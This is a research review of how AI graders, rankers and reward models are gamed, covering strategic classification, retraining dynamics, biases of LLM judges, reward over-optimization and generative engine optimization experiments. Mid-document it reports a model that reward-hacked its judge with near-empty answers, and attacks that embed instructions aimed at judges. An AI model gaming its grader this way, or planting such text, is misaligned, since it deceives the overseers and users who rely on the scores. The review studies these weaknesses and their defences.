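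In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming from improvement by cause and effect. A rule encourages improvement if people's true quality rises, on average, once they have responded to it, and otherwise it encourages gaming. Their example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. The rule improves applicants if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers merely happen to contribute more, applicants will contribute more without getting better at the job.

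A grader trained on existing pages may learn that pages with comparison tables are good. This could be because tables help readers or because careful authors like tables. The same data can fit both explanations, so someone has to add tables to pages and see whether readers do better. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that reliably encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which.

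They also show that a rule can encourage improvement by rewarding a feature that does nothing for quality. Suppose a grader of tent reviews favours photos of muddy tents. The mud doesn't help readers, but if the easiest way to get the photo is to go camping in bad weather, the review will probably improve too. Once an image generator can add the mud, the same rule encourages gaming instead.

### Repeated retraining

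Owners often wait until the grader starts to fail and then retrain it on newer data. They don't usually work out the authors' best response in advance. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study where this retraining leads. A prediction is performative if it affects what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, in which the grader's rule changes the texts it grades.

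Let θ stand for the grader's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once the owner puts that grader to use. There are two natural goals:

- **A stable point** is a grader with the lowest error on the data that it brings about itself. Retraining on those data gives the same grader again.
- **An optimal point** is a grader with the lowest error when each possible grader faces its own D(θ).

These sound alike, but in a stable point the data stay fixed while the owner compares graders, and in an optimal point the data change with the grader. A simplified version of one of the paper's examples shows the difference. A coin's chance of landing heads depends on the published forecast:

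chance of heads = 0.6 + 0.2 × forecast

A forecaster who starts at 0.7 sees heads 74% of the time and changes the forecast to 0.74. The chance of heads then becomes 0.748, then 0.7496, and the forecasts settle at the stable point of 0.75, where the forecast is exactly right. But a forecast of 0.83 has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

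Retraining is certain to settle down if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the grader. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that the owner minimises. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.2 for the coin. For this bound to guarantee convergence, authors must not react too strongly to small changes in the grader.

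If authors adapt to the grader, retraining it may go back and forth forever. Suppose spammers add tables whenever the grader rewards them. Tables then stop being a sign of a good page, so the retrained grader ignores them and the spammers stop adding them. Tables become a good sign again, and the next grader rewards them. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions that guarantee retraining will settle, and show that it can fail to settle if any one of them is missing. One condition is that the loss function be strongly convex, which is generally not true of large neural networks. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most AI graders, though their retraining may still settle.

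Retraining can settle on a poor grader. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the grader. The points can lie far apart when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which ε is more than half of γ/β but still below it, so retraining reliably converges, but to the grader with the highest error.

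A grader can have low error even when the pages are bad. If every tent reviewer copies the same dull template and the grader correctly gives each page a 4, its error is zero. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable, however they influence events, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

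### Competition for the top place

In a ranking, an author's success also depends on what other authors do. Most search methods follow the probability ranking principle, which orders pages by how likely they are to be relevant. This is the best policy for a fixed set of pages, but authors change their pages in response to the ranking.

*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) represents each page as a point in space. Publishers want to be closest to the point that best answers the query, but they lose utility by moving away from the page they originally wanted to write. For example, two publishers might both start at 0, with the ideal answer at 1. The top place adds 1 to a publisher's utility, and moving a distance x subtracts 0.8 × x².

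If both stay at 0, they share the top place and get 0.5 each. One of them then moves to 0.1, which costs 0.008, and takes the whole prize. The other moves to 0.2, and they keep overtaking each other until one reaches 1. Matching that page would leave each publisher with 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the loser returns to 0. The winner then no longer needs to be so close to the query and moves back too, and the cycle repeats. Madmon and colleagues prove that this game has no equilibrium whenever the cost factor is above 0.5. In an equilibrium, neither publisher could gain by changing only its own page.

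With a cost factor below 0.5, a tie at 1 is worthwhile for both publishers, so they stay there. A lower cost factor for editing can therefore end the race, but the two pages end up identical.

The search engine can calm the race by sharing out exposure more evenly. Madmon and colleagues tested a softmax rule, which gives closer pages a larger share without giving the closest one everything. It settled in almost all their simulations, although they also found a case in which it cycles. A linear rule, in which a page's share depends on how much closer it is than its rivals on average, always settles. At its steepest setting each publisher ends up at a weighted average of the original page and the ideal answer:

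final page = (ideal answer + λn × original page) / (1 + λn)

Here λ is the cost factor and n is the number of publishers. In the example, both pages are at 0.38 when λ = 0.8 and at 0.71 when λ = 0.2. However, the rule must become flatter as publishers are added. With many publishers it barely rewards relevance, so it suits a niche topic better than the whole web.

AI answers add a complication because publishers' pages can change the answer they are trying to match. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who want an answer system to cite them. The system cites pages close to its answer, which it writes partly from those same pages. If the closest page gets all the credit, there may again be no equilibrium, and only a narrow family of linear rules guarantees one. In the simulations, stable systems sometimes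 served users and publishers worse than unstable ones. An owner therefore has reason to measure the quality of the answers directly, even when the cited pages have stopped changing.

### Why authors copy the winner

Real publishers see who won, but they don't know the ideal answer or the ranking formula. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) analyses a repeated contest in which authors know only that the hidden formula has a single peak, meaning that each feature has a best amount and the score falls with more or less of it. This is a natural belief about keywords, since adding a few helps but adding too many looks like spam.

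Each ranking then rules out some positions for the peak. If a page with 5 keywords beats one with 2, the peak can't be at 2 or below, so the loser should add keywords. Moving towards the winner gives the loser a chance at the top place with little effort, and the winner has no reason to change. Raifer and colleagues prove that this behaviour is an equilibrium for authors who want to minimise their regret, the gap between what they earned and what they could have earned had they known the formula.

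They then ran a contest in which 52 students wrote short texts for 31 queries over eight rounds and earned course credit for ranking well. The students saw the rankings but not the formula, which did not have a single peak. Losing texts that eventually won had gradually become more like earlier winners in how often they used the query's words and in their share of very common words. A program that looked only at how texts had changed relative to the previous winner correctly classed 88% of them as winners or losers, compared with 75% for calling every text a loser.

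This is good evidence that people copy winners when the ranking is their only information. The strength of the effect on the web is less clear, because publishers there have more to lose by abandoning their own subject. The contest, by contrast, rewarded students for moving away from the example text they all started with.

Copying also spreads the winner's faults. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) warns that a top-ranked page with false claims can influence the pages that imitate it. The paper also explains how ranking by relevance alone can reduce variety. Suppose our tent review contains the web's only instructions for mending a particular zip. The review ranks badly for "best light tent", so the reviewer cuts the section on zips to make the page more focused. The page moves up and the web loses those instructions, even though nobody has spammed or lied.

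One proposed remedy is to make the ranking partly random. If two pages are about equally relevant, the search engine sometimes puts the broader one first, so the reviewer has less reason to cut the section on zips. In the game that Kurland and Tennenholtz describe, this produces a better worst case than ranking strictly by relevance. But in that game the search engine's relevance judgments are always correct, while a real search engine can only estimate relevance.

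### Where real AI graders break the assumptions

Most of these models assume that authors know the rule, but authors who face a secret ranker have to guess it. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because outsiders can learn a rule from its decisions. Secrecy also means the owner no longer knows what authors believe the rule is. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that nearly all methods for resisting gaming assume that authors respond to the real rule, and finds that this assumption can mislead an owner who keeps the rule hidden.

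Costs can also change. Language models have made rewriting easier, and a grader can affect costs because firms build tools for whatever it rewards. In the example, c may have fallen again a year after the owner raised the threshold to 7. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) models an owner whose decisions change future costs in ways that are hard to predict, but most of the theory treats costs as given.

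Few authors calculate a best response. Some have never heard of generative engine optimization (GEO), and others follow advice that doesn't work. Milli and colleagues accept that people are unlikely to respond as precisely as their model assumes. Imprecise responses could make the harm smaller than the theory predicts. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), which models many rounds of adaptation and retraining, finds that classification suffers less when more people imitate others. An author who hands the job to an AI agent may behave more as the models assume.

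Work on ranking games mostly leaves out dishonest edits. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026), like earlier studies, considers only changes that do not lower a page's quality. The loss of variety in these models therefore comes from legitimate editing, and invented reviews would be an additional problem.

Finally, Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same grader always produces the same data, whenever the owner uses it. On the web, old pages remain after a grader changes, and authors keep the tools and habits they acquired under the old one, so an owner who returned to an earlier grader would not get the earlier web back. The models of search and AI answers also end when the pages are published, and none includes a player who trains a new language model on those pages.

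## Laboratory tests of judges and reward models

Even the owner of an AI grader doesn't know exactly what earns a high score, because nobody wrote the rule down. This differs from the usual assumption in models of strategic authors, that the grader's owner chose the rule and understands it. Researchers have to find out what an AI grader scores highly by experiment, changing one feature of a text at a time and looking for changes that raise the score without making the text better.

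### Length, order and tone

Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that many LLM judges preferred longer answers, and that the verdict could depend on which answer came first. Newer judges behave differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran two judges from a 2024 study and five models from 2026 through the same tests. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, altered one feature, and counted the verdicts that changed. A judge may change its verdict when given the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted those changes. If padding an answer changes 10 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, padding accounts for 6.

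Swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of verdicts for one of the older judges and 21% for the other. It changed no more than 6% for any of the 2026 models.

The order in which answers appear still affects some judges in common use. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models released up to March 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked each position almost exactly half the time, while the small model Qwen 3 8B picked one position about 69% of the time. Despite this bias, Qwen gave nearly the same verdicts when the test was repeated, so consistency is poor evidence of fairness.

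The preference for length has weakened and in some judges reversed. All five of the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked good answers down for padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found differences between model families, with three of its five judges preferring padded answers, Claude leaning towards the shorter version, and GPT-4o roughly neutral. All five usually chose correctly when the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off.

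Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, although they used only one set of grading instructions. This is compatible with the other results, because a judge that rewards completeness and penalizes padding could show no overall preference for length.

Reward models vary in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics. One picked the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was wordy and 50% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise. A tent reviewer who pads a page to please one grader may score lower with another.

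Tone and citations affect the newer judges at least as much as the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing an explanation. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Some of this drop may reflect sound judgment, since an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear. Invented citations counted against an answer, though the 2024 study had described judges as trusting them. Some of these citations were implausible, so the result doesn't show how judges treat real ones.

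The typed decision models and the 2026 language models tended to make mistakes on the same prompts, so an author who finds a weakness in one grader may be able to use it on others. Most of the altered features changed the verdict only when it was close. The typed decision models flipped 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, compared with 3% of those they had given with more than 90%. But the probability often moved by more than ten percentage points without changing the verdict. Such a shift doesn't matter when a grader is choosing between two answers, but it could change the order of many similar pages if a search company ranked them by that probability.

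Judges' agreement with people is also harder to interpret than the headline figures suggest. The best judge on one benchmark in Norman and colleagues' study matched the human choice 85% of the time. They also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This judge's kappa was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so correcting for chance explains only part of the drop. The 85% figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, and disagreements over ties probably explain much of the rest.

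### Do judges favour their own writing?

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference correlated with their ability to recognise them. If this were true of graders generally, authors could gain an advantage just by writing with the model that grades their work.

A judge may choose its own bad answer because the question is hard rather than because it prefers its own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these two explanations. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured how likely the judge was to vote for the replacement. Only the difference between the two figures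 can count as self-preference.

For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of general requests, the first figure was 38%, but the difference was only 5 percentage points. On reading comprehension, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers less often than for other models'. About half of the results from four earlier studies, including Panickssery's, stayed statistically significant when the studies were rerun.

Some self-preference remained after the correction. Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own poor answers by 23 points, and within the Qwen2.5 family the gap grew from zero in the smallest models to 12 points at 32 billion parameters. Most of the judges were several generations old. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, tested newer ones and found no strong tendency for frontier models to be lenient towards their own families. It covers only one subject, but the claim that judges generally favour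 their own writing now looks too strong. A separate concern is preference leakage, in which a judge may favour models trained on its outputs.

### Retrievers and machine-written passages

Before a language model can judge or cite a page, a retriever has to find it. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and scores each passage by how well its list matches the query's. In 2024 Dai and colleagues reported that such retrievers ranked machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. They called this effect source bias.

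In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the result and traced where the preference came from. They mixed human-written passages with versions that Llama 2 had reworded, and ran each retriever at different stages of training. The table shows how often Contriever, a widely used retriever, ranked a correct passage of each type first.

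| Test questions | Stage of training | Human version first | Machine version first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | Before relevance training | 28% | 23% |
| Scientific claims | After relevance training | 24% | 31% |
| General questions | Before relevance training | 24% | 20% |
| General questions | After relevance training | 26% | 33% |

Relevance training used MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with passages labelled as relevant. The training reversed Contriever's preference on both sets of questions. Other retrievers had mixed preferences before it and favoured machine-written text afterwards.

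*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. The five retrievers that relied mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in almost every test, while the others varied. Making the machine-written passages longer than the human ones did not reverse the preference.

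Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a retriever can learn to treat a general style as a sign of relevance. Passages labelled relevant in the training data are more predictable to a language model than the rest and use slightly more specific words, and machine-written passages share both features. However, predictability correlated only very weakly with retrieval scores, at about −0.03. Xion and Nejdl also found that predictability, measured with the retriever's own encoder, agreed with relevance little better than chance. Style may well be the cause, but predictability captures at most a small part of it.

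Huang and colleagues reduced this preference by balancing the style of relevant and irrelevant passages during training, and also by removing the style-related part of a trained retriever's numbers.

If the tent reviewer asks a chatbot to tidy up some notes, source bias may make the page easier to retrieve as a side effect. Such pages could then add to the bias if retrievers are trained on them. Xion and Nejdl found that training a retriever on machine-written passages gave it a pronounced preference for them, but they had replaced every passage in the training set with a machine-written one, so the experiment doesn't show what a partly machine-written web would do.

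### Pushing too hard on a reward model

The experiments so far have changed a text only once. A training run makes many thousands of adjustments, so small flaws in the reward model can have a large effect.

In 2023 Leo Gao and two colleagues at OpenAI designed an experiment to measure this. Asking people to score every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. The experiment worked as follows:

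1. The gold model compares pairs of answers, as human raters would.
2. The researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on those choices.
3. They optimise a language model's answers to score highly with the proxy.
4. As the proxy score rises, they also score the answers with the gold model.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes what they found. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of K, a measure of how far the language model's answers had moved from where they started. Then it fell, a pattern called over-optimization. A made-up formula with this shape is:

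gold score = √K − 0.1 × K

The gold score is 1.6 at K = 4, peaks at 2.5 at K = 25, falls back to 1.6 at K = 64, and reaches zero at K = 100. The proxy score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

In the early part of the curve, optimising for an imperfect grader improved the answers, so some adaptation to a proxy can be good for everyone. Outside the laboratory, though, it is hard to know when to stop because there is no gold score to check. The gold score also comes from a model, and if that model shares flaws with the proxy, people might see the decline begin earlier than the gold score shows.

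Later studies found similar curves when developers trained a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less. The 2023 study also varied the amount of preference data but found no formula for its effect, so a developer can't calculate how much optimization a given amount of data will support.

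### Answers with almost nothing in them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that found an unexpected shortcut while being trained to solve problems. A large language model judged each solution against a reference answer. During training, the solutions shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model was writing only a phrase that announces a solution, then stopping, and the judge kept marking these replies correct.

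The researchers then tried ten near-empty replies on a range of judges. Some were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and others were stock openings with no working or answer. Two large open models accepted a stock opening alone between 60% and 90% of the time on most of the five test sets. The table shows how often each grader accepted these replies, first averaged over all replies and test sets and then for the worst combination.

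| Grader | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Reward model with ordinary training | 1% | 12% |
| Repaired reward model (7B) | 0.1% | 3% |

To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then trained a new reward model on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. None of the ten test replies appeared among the fragments, so the model had learned something more general than a list of replies to reject. It agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did (kappa of 0.90), so it had not simply become stricter.

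However, most of the improvement didn't depend on the fragments. A reward model trained only on the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted just 1% of the near-empty replies, and adding the fragments mainly helped with the worst cases. The researchers also chose their test replies before they built the repaired model, so the near-zero rate doesn't show how well the model would resist someone searching for new weaknesses. Updates against link spam also looked best before spammers adapted to them.

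Some other remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and then taking a majority vote lowered the average error rate of the largest Qwen2.5 model from 67% to 51%, but raised a smaller one's from 13% to 40%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked well for mathematics, where comparing the final answers is often enough, but a judge can't tell whether a tent review answers a camper's question without seeing the question.

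### Deliberate attacks

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, tested 15 attacks and 8 defences across 13 models using *RobustJudge*, a suite that tests judges against texts written to mislead them. Like a web author, the attacker can change only the submitted text, but some of the attacks also require access to the judge's instructions or internal probabilities.

The strongest attack combined several kinds of misleading text, including instructions addressed to the judge. It succeeded about 95% of the time when four judges scored single translations, but any undeserved rise in the score, however small, counted as a success. GPT-5, for example, gave higher scores in 83% of cases across a range of attacks, but by only about one point out of ten on average. Success was harder in the comparison test, where the judge had to prefer a deliberately poor translation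 to a good reference translation. The combined attack still succeeded in 51% of those cases.

More elaborate attacks were not generally better. Several attacks that searched automatically for effective wording did poorly against a judge other than the model used in the search. A web author who practises on a public model would face the same problem.

Failure rates depended heavily on the template, the standard wording that tells a judge how to grade. Under one attack, Mistral-7B's failure rate was 38% with a plain template and 96% with a more detailed one. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing templates moved the rate from 7% to 73%. Li and colleagues then improved a template piece by piece, and average failure rates fell sharply on some judges. But on OpenChat, the model they had used to design it, the new template did slightly worse than two of the three standard ones. A judge's owner therefore has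 to test the exact combination of model and template in use.

The defences had drawbacks too. The one that blocked the most attacks, by altering how the text was split into tokens, cut the success rate from about 60% to 17% but preserved only 30% of the judge's normal scoring on honest texts. Using another language model to screen submissions cut the rate to 27% but wrongly rejected a third of the honest ones.

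The researchers also tested a commercial service, Alibaba Cloud's PAI-Judge, without access to its workings. Simple attacks barely moved its scores. They then used the returned scores to guide repeated rewrites of a flawed answer, which did not reliably help either. Adding long stretches of irrelevant text to the rewritten answer made the overall score vary between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the length. On the more expensive version of the service, the score dropped to about 1 at some lengths. This test used a single answer, so it shows that the service can fail but not how often. An attacker who guesses the length wrong can also end up with a lower score.

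### Unfamiliar text

Graders can also fail when the text is unlike what their developers tested them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges that decide whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. The researchers used five methods to coax harmful replies out of four open models, and collected 6,642 human-verified labels. The style of the replies varied with the model, the method and the subject. On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, the four judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

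These were unusually hard cases. The researchers labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that any judge would get right. People considered 22% of the flagged replies harmful. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, selecting replies this way will make all of them look bad. The audit therefore doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary text, and it doesn't directly measure how well they grade web pages.

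It does show that when a judge picks out the successes from many attempts, some of those picks can be the judge's mistakes. One method, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest success rate in one comparison according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. More attempts gave the judge more chances to make a mistake. Having several judges vote did not solve this, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. An author who generates many drafts and keeps the one with the best score runs a similar risk of choosing a draft that the grader scored too highly by mistake.

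### From a chat answer to a web page

Many of these experiments need quick scores for thousands of texts. Researchers can get those scores from a downloaded quality classifier but not from a search engine.

The tasks differ as well. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges may score one text, compare two, or rank a longer list. Most of the tests here used one or two texts. When Li and colleagues raised the number of candidates from two to ten, attacked answers generally won less often, with the steepest fall between two and three. They ran this test on only one small judge and with at most ten candidates, whereas a search engine starts with far more pages.

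The judge also receives a chat answer whole and only has to grade it. A tent review must first get past a retriever, which may favour different features, and the search engine may also count links and the site's reputation. A polished tone might help at one stage and hurt at another. To find out whether an edit raises a page's rank, researchers have to put the edited page back among its competitors and rerun the search.

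## Experiments in which pages are rewritten to please an AI ranker

The simplest way to test an edit is to change one page, leave its competitors alone and run the same query again. Larger experiments let many authors rewrite at once, or have them compete over 20 or 30 rounds. Nearly all of this work uses simulated search systems, so it shows how adaptation could change search results but not how much real authors adapt.

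### Rewriting one page

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* and ran the first large experiment on the practice. For each of 1,000 test questions, they fetched the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an answer that cited them. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, told a language model to edit it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

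The GEO experiments measured visibility mainly by a page's share of the words in the AI's answer. Earlier sentences count for more, with a weight that falls from about 1 at the start to about 0.37 at the end. The shares of the five pages add up to 100, so a typical page starts near 20. Adding quotations worked best, raising the average share from 19.3 to 27.2. This relative gain of 41% is the main source of the popular claim that GEO raises visibility by up to 40%.

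*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, explains that the figure doesn't mean 40% more people will visit the page or that a search is 40% more likely to find it, because the researchers had already given all five pages to the model. The researchers also tried 200 questions on Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, where quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1. But they uploaded the pages as files, so Perplexity didn't have to find them either.

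Some of the edits may also have added false information. In one published example, the editing model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about robots at work, and the article's visibility rose by 65.5%. Martinez notes that the experiment did not strongly require added statistics or references to be true. An honest author would have to find a real figure, which takes longer and may be less impressive.

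The gains from single edits look smaller on newer models. *Beyond the Vacuum* tests the same nine edits on the same questions with two newer open models. The table shows the average share of the answer that went to the edited page.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
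| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Add search keywords | 17.7 | 20.5 | 21.7 |

Quotations now bring a relative gain of 10% to 12%, and statistics 11% to 15%. The editing instructions changed between the two studies, so the newer models may not account for the whole difference.

*Beyond the Vacuum* trained a small model to read a page alongside its competitors and choose a combination from 15 possible edits. These combinations raised the average share to 32.6 on gpt-oss and 29.6 on Llama, nearly four times the gain from the best single edit. General advice such as "add statistics" may therefore be a poor guide to what a specialised tool can achieve.

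Tools that rewrite pages to please an AI ranker don't necessarily make the answers worse. Wu and colleagues report that their system's learned rewriting rules raised a page's visibility without making the engine's answers less useful, and worked better than adversarial tricks. *E-GEO* (2025) describes a similar search for good rewriting instructions in online shopping. The search found a strategy that worked across products and across five answer engines. When the researchers added a clause to the engine's prompt that flagged questionable content, overt manipulation carried a penalty and the search moved towards non-manipulative prose.

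### When competitors rewrite too

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found these edits much less effective. They tested more than 1,900 queries in six areas: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. They recorded how many places earlier or later the answer cited a page after an edit, rather than counting words.

Of 54 combinations of edit and area, only three gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most successful edit put a summary at the top of the page to guide the language model. In retail, it moved 26% of pages up and 13% down, for an average gain of 0.36 places. Adding statistics, which had done well in the 2023 experiment, moved pages on debate questions down by 0.8 places.

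The order in which the model received the pages affected their ranking far more than the edits did. Moving an unedited retail page to the top of the input raised it 2.77 places on average. In a real system the search engine decides that order, so a tent reviewer might gain more from ordinary search engine optimization than from any of these edits.

Puerto and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier results to the choice of measure, since an answer can devote more words to a page without citing it sooner. Martinez also thinks the results can be reconciled because they concern different outcomes. This is probably only part of the explanation, because quotations in the 2023 paper also raised a score based on position alone from 19.3 to 27.3, about as much as they raised the word count. The studies also used different models and subject areas.

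Then Puerto and colleagues let up to ten authors use the same edit. The average gain per adopter fell steadily as more authors joined in, and approached zero when all ten had. This is partly arithmetic. One page can only move up a list if another moves down, so the average gain can fall even if the edit still works. An author who refuses to edit while nine competitors do may well lose places, so all ten have a reason to continue even though the group gains nothing.

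Some pages can still gain visibility when every page is edited. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages, the visibility of the page Google had ranked fifth rose by 115%, while that of the top page fell by 30%. They hoped that generative engine optimization (GEO) would help small sites compete with large ones, but the fifth page had already reached the model, and most small sites never do. Martinez reports that rewriting a page to attract citations can make it harder to retrieve, and that none of the 45 studies showed an effect on retrieval that was stable across platforms.

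### Twenty rounds of copying the winners

Authors who lose usually keep editing. In the student contest that Raifer and colleagues ran, losers gradually copied the winners, and *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes the same behaviour in contests between AI agents.

Authors who copy a winning page can see what it looks like but not why it won. *Driving the Herd* (2021) describes a contest in which the researchers planted a top-ranked text that lacked the words of the query. The competing students knew that search engines reward those words, but they removed them from their own texts anyway. They started putting them back only in the last round or two, presumably because their rankings had suffered.

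CHASE, the simulation by Gao and colleagues, automates this kind of copying. It starts with documents from the same six areas as C-SEO Bench, using 20 queries per area and five to ten documents per query. Each round has up to four steps:

1. **Rank.** A language model orders the documents for each query. It does this five times with the documents shuffled, and the simulation averages the results.
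2. **Find the winning features.** A program measures 25 features of every document, such as its length, headings, citations and similarity to the query. It labels the top 10% as winners, finds the five features that best separate them from the rest, and takes the winners' average on each as a target.
3. **Rewrite.** Each losing document has about a 29% chance of a rewrite that moves it towards the targets. The instructions forbid new facts, and the simulation rejects any rewrite that changes the length by more than half.
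4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, another model scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

A document that loses every time is rewritten about six times in 20 rounds. The researchers ran the simulation five times in each area with different random seeds. To reduce the risk that a model would favour text from its own family, they used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rank the documents, GPT-5.4-mini to rewrite them and Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge their quality. They also checked that the ranking was a reasonable proxy for visibility. When the ranker wrote an answer with citations, a cited document had outranked an uncited one in about 85% of comparisons.

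Documents move towards the targets because the rewriter has instructions to move them, so the more interesting result is whether documents closer to the targets are still better. The alignment measure is the correlation between two rankings of all the documents, one by how closely they match the winners' features and the other by their quality scores. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

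| Area | Alignment at start | Alignment after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment fell in all six areas, by 0.018 to 0.107, meaning that a document that resembled the winners was less likely to be good than before. The overall quality of the documents changed much less. It rose in retail, fell noticeably in books, and changed by less than a tenth of a point in the other four areas.

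These correlations between matching the winners and quality were weak at the start of the simulation, even for web questions. They also declined unevenly. Alignment for news was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start, so a simulation that ended then would have shown an improvement. For retail, it fell to 0.008 after five rounds and then partly recovered.

Gao and colleagues repeated the simulation in three areas with randomly chosen targets to check whether rewriting alone could explain the decline. Alignment hardly changed in retail (+0.001), rose slightly in debate (+0.014) and fell by 0.036 in news. When the targets were the winners' features, it had fallen by 0.047 in retail, 0.065 in debate and 0.104 in news. This is good evidence that copying the winners contributed to the decline, though ordinary rewriting may account for about a third of it in news. The comparison is less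 convincing for debate, because alignment in the random-target version started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall.

The rewriter mostly followed its instructions. A separate model checked 3,472 rewrites and found invented content in 3.4% of them, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. The researchers conclude that errors did not build up, because later rewrites passed the check at least as often as early ones. But the checker compared each rewrite only with the previous version, so it would miss any false claim already in that version. If the errors were independent, a document rewritten six times would have almost a one-in-five chance of gaining invented content.

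The measure of quality here also relies mainly on one model's scores. Three people scored 60 of the documents, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.58. That is enough to support a broad trend, but changes of a few hundredths of a point remain uncertain.

Gao and colleagues list several other limits. The ranker never changes, whereas a search company would probably update it. The simulated authors get an unusually clear signal and don't plan ahead or think about their competitors. A feature outside the measured 25 might explain both rank and quality, and the results don't cover what happens after round 20. The simulation also leaves out retrieval, so every document remains in the contest even after a bad rewrite.

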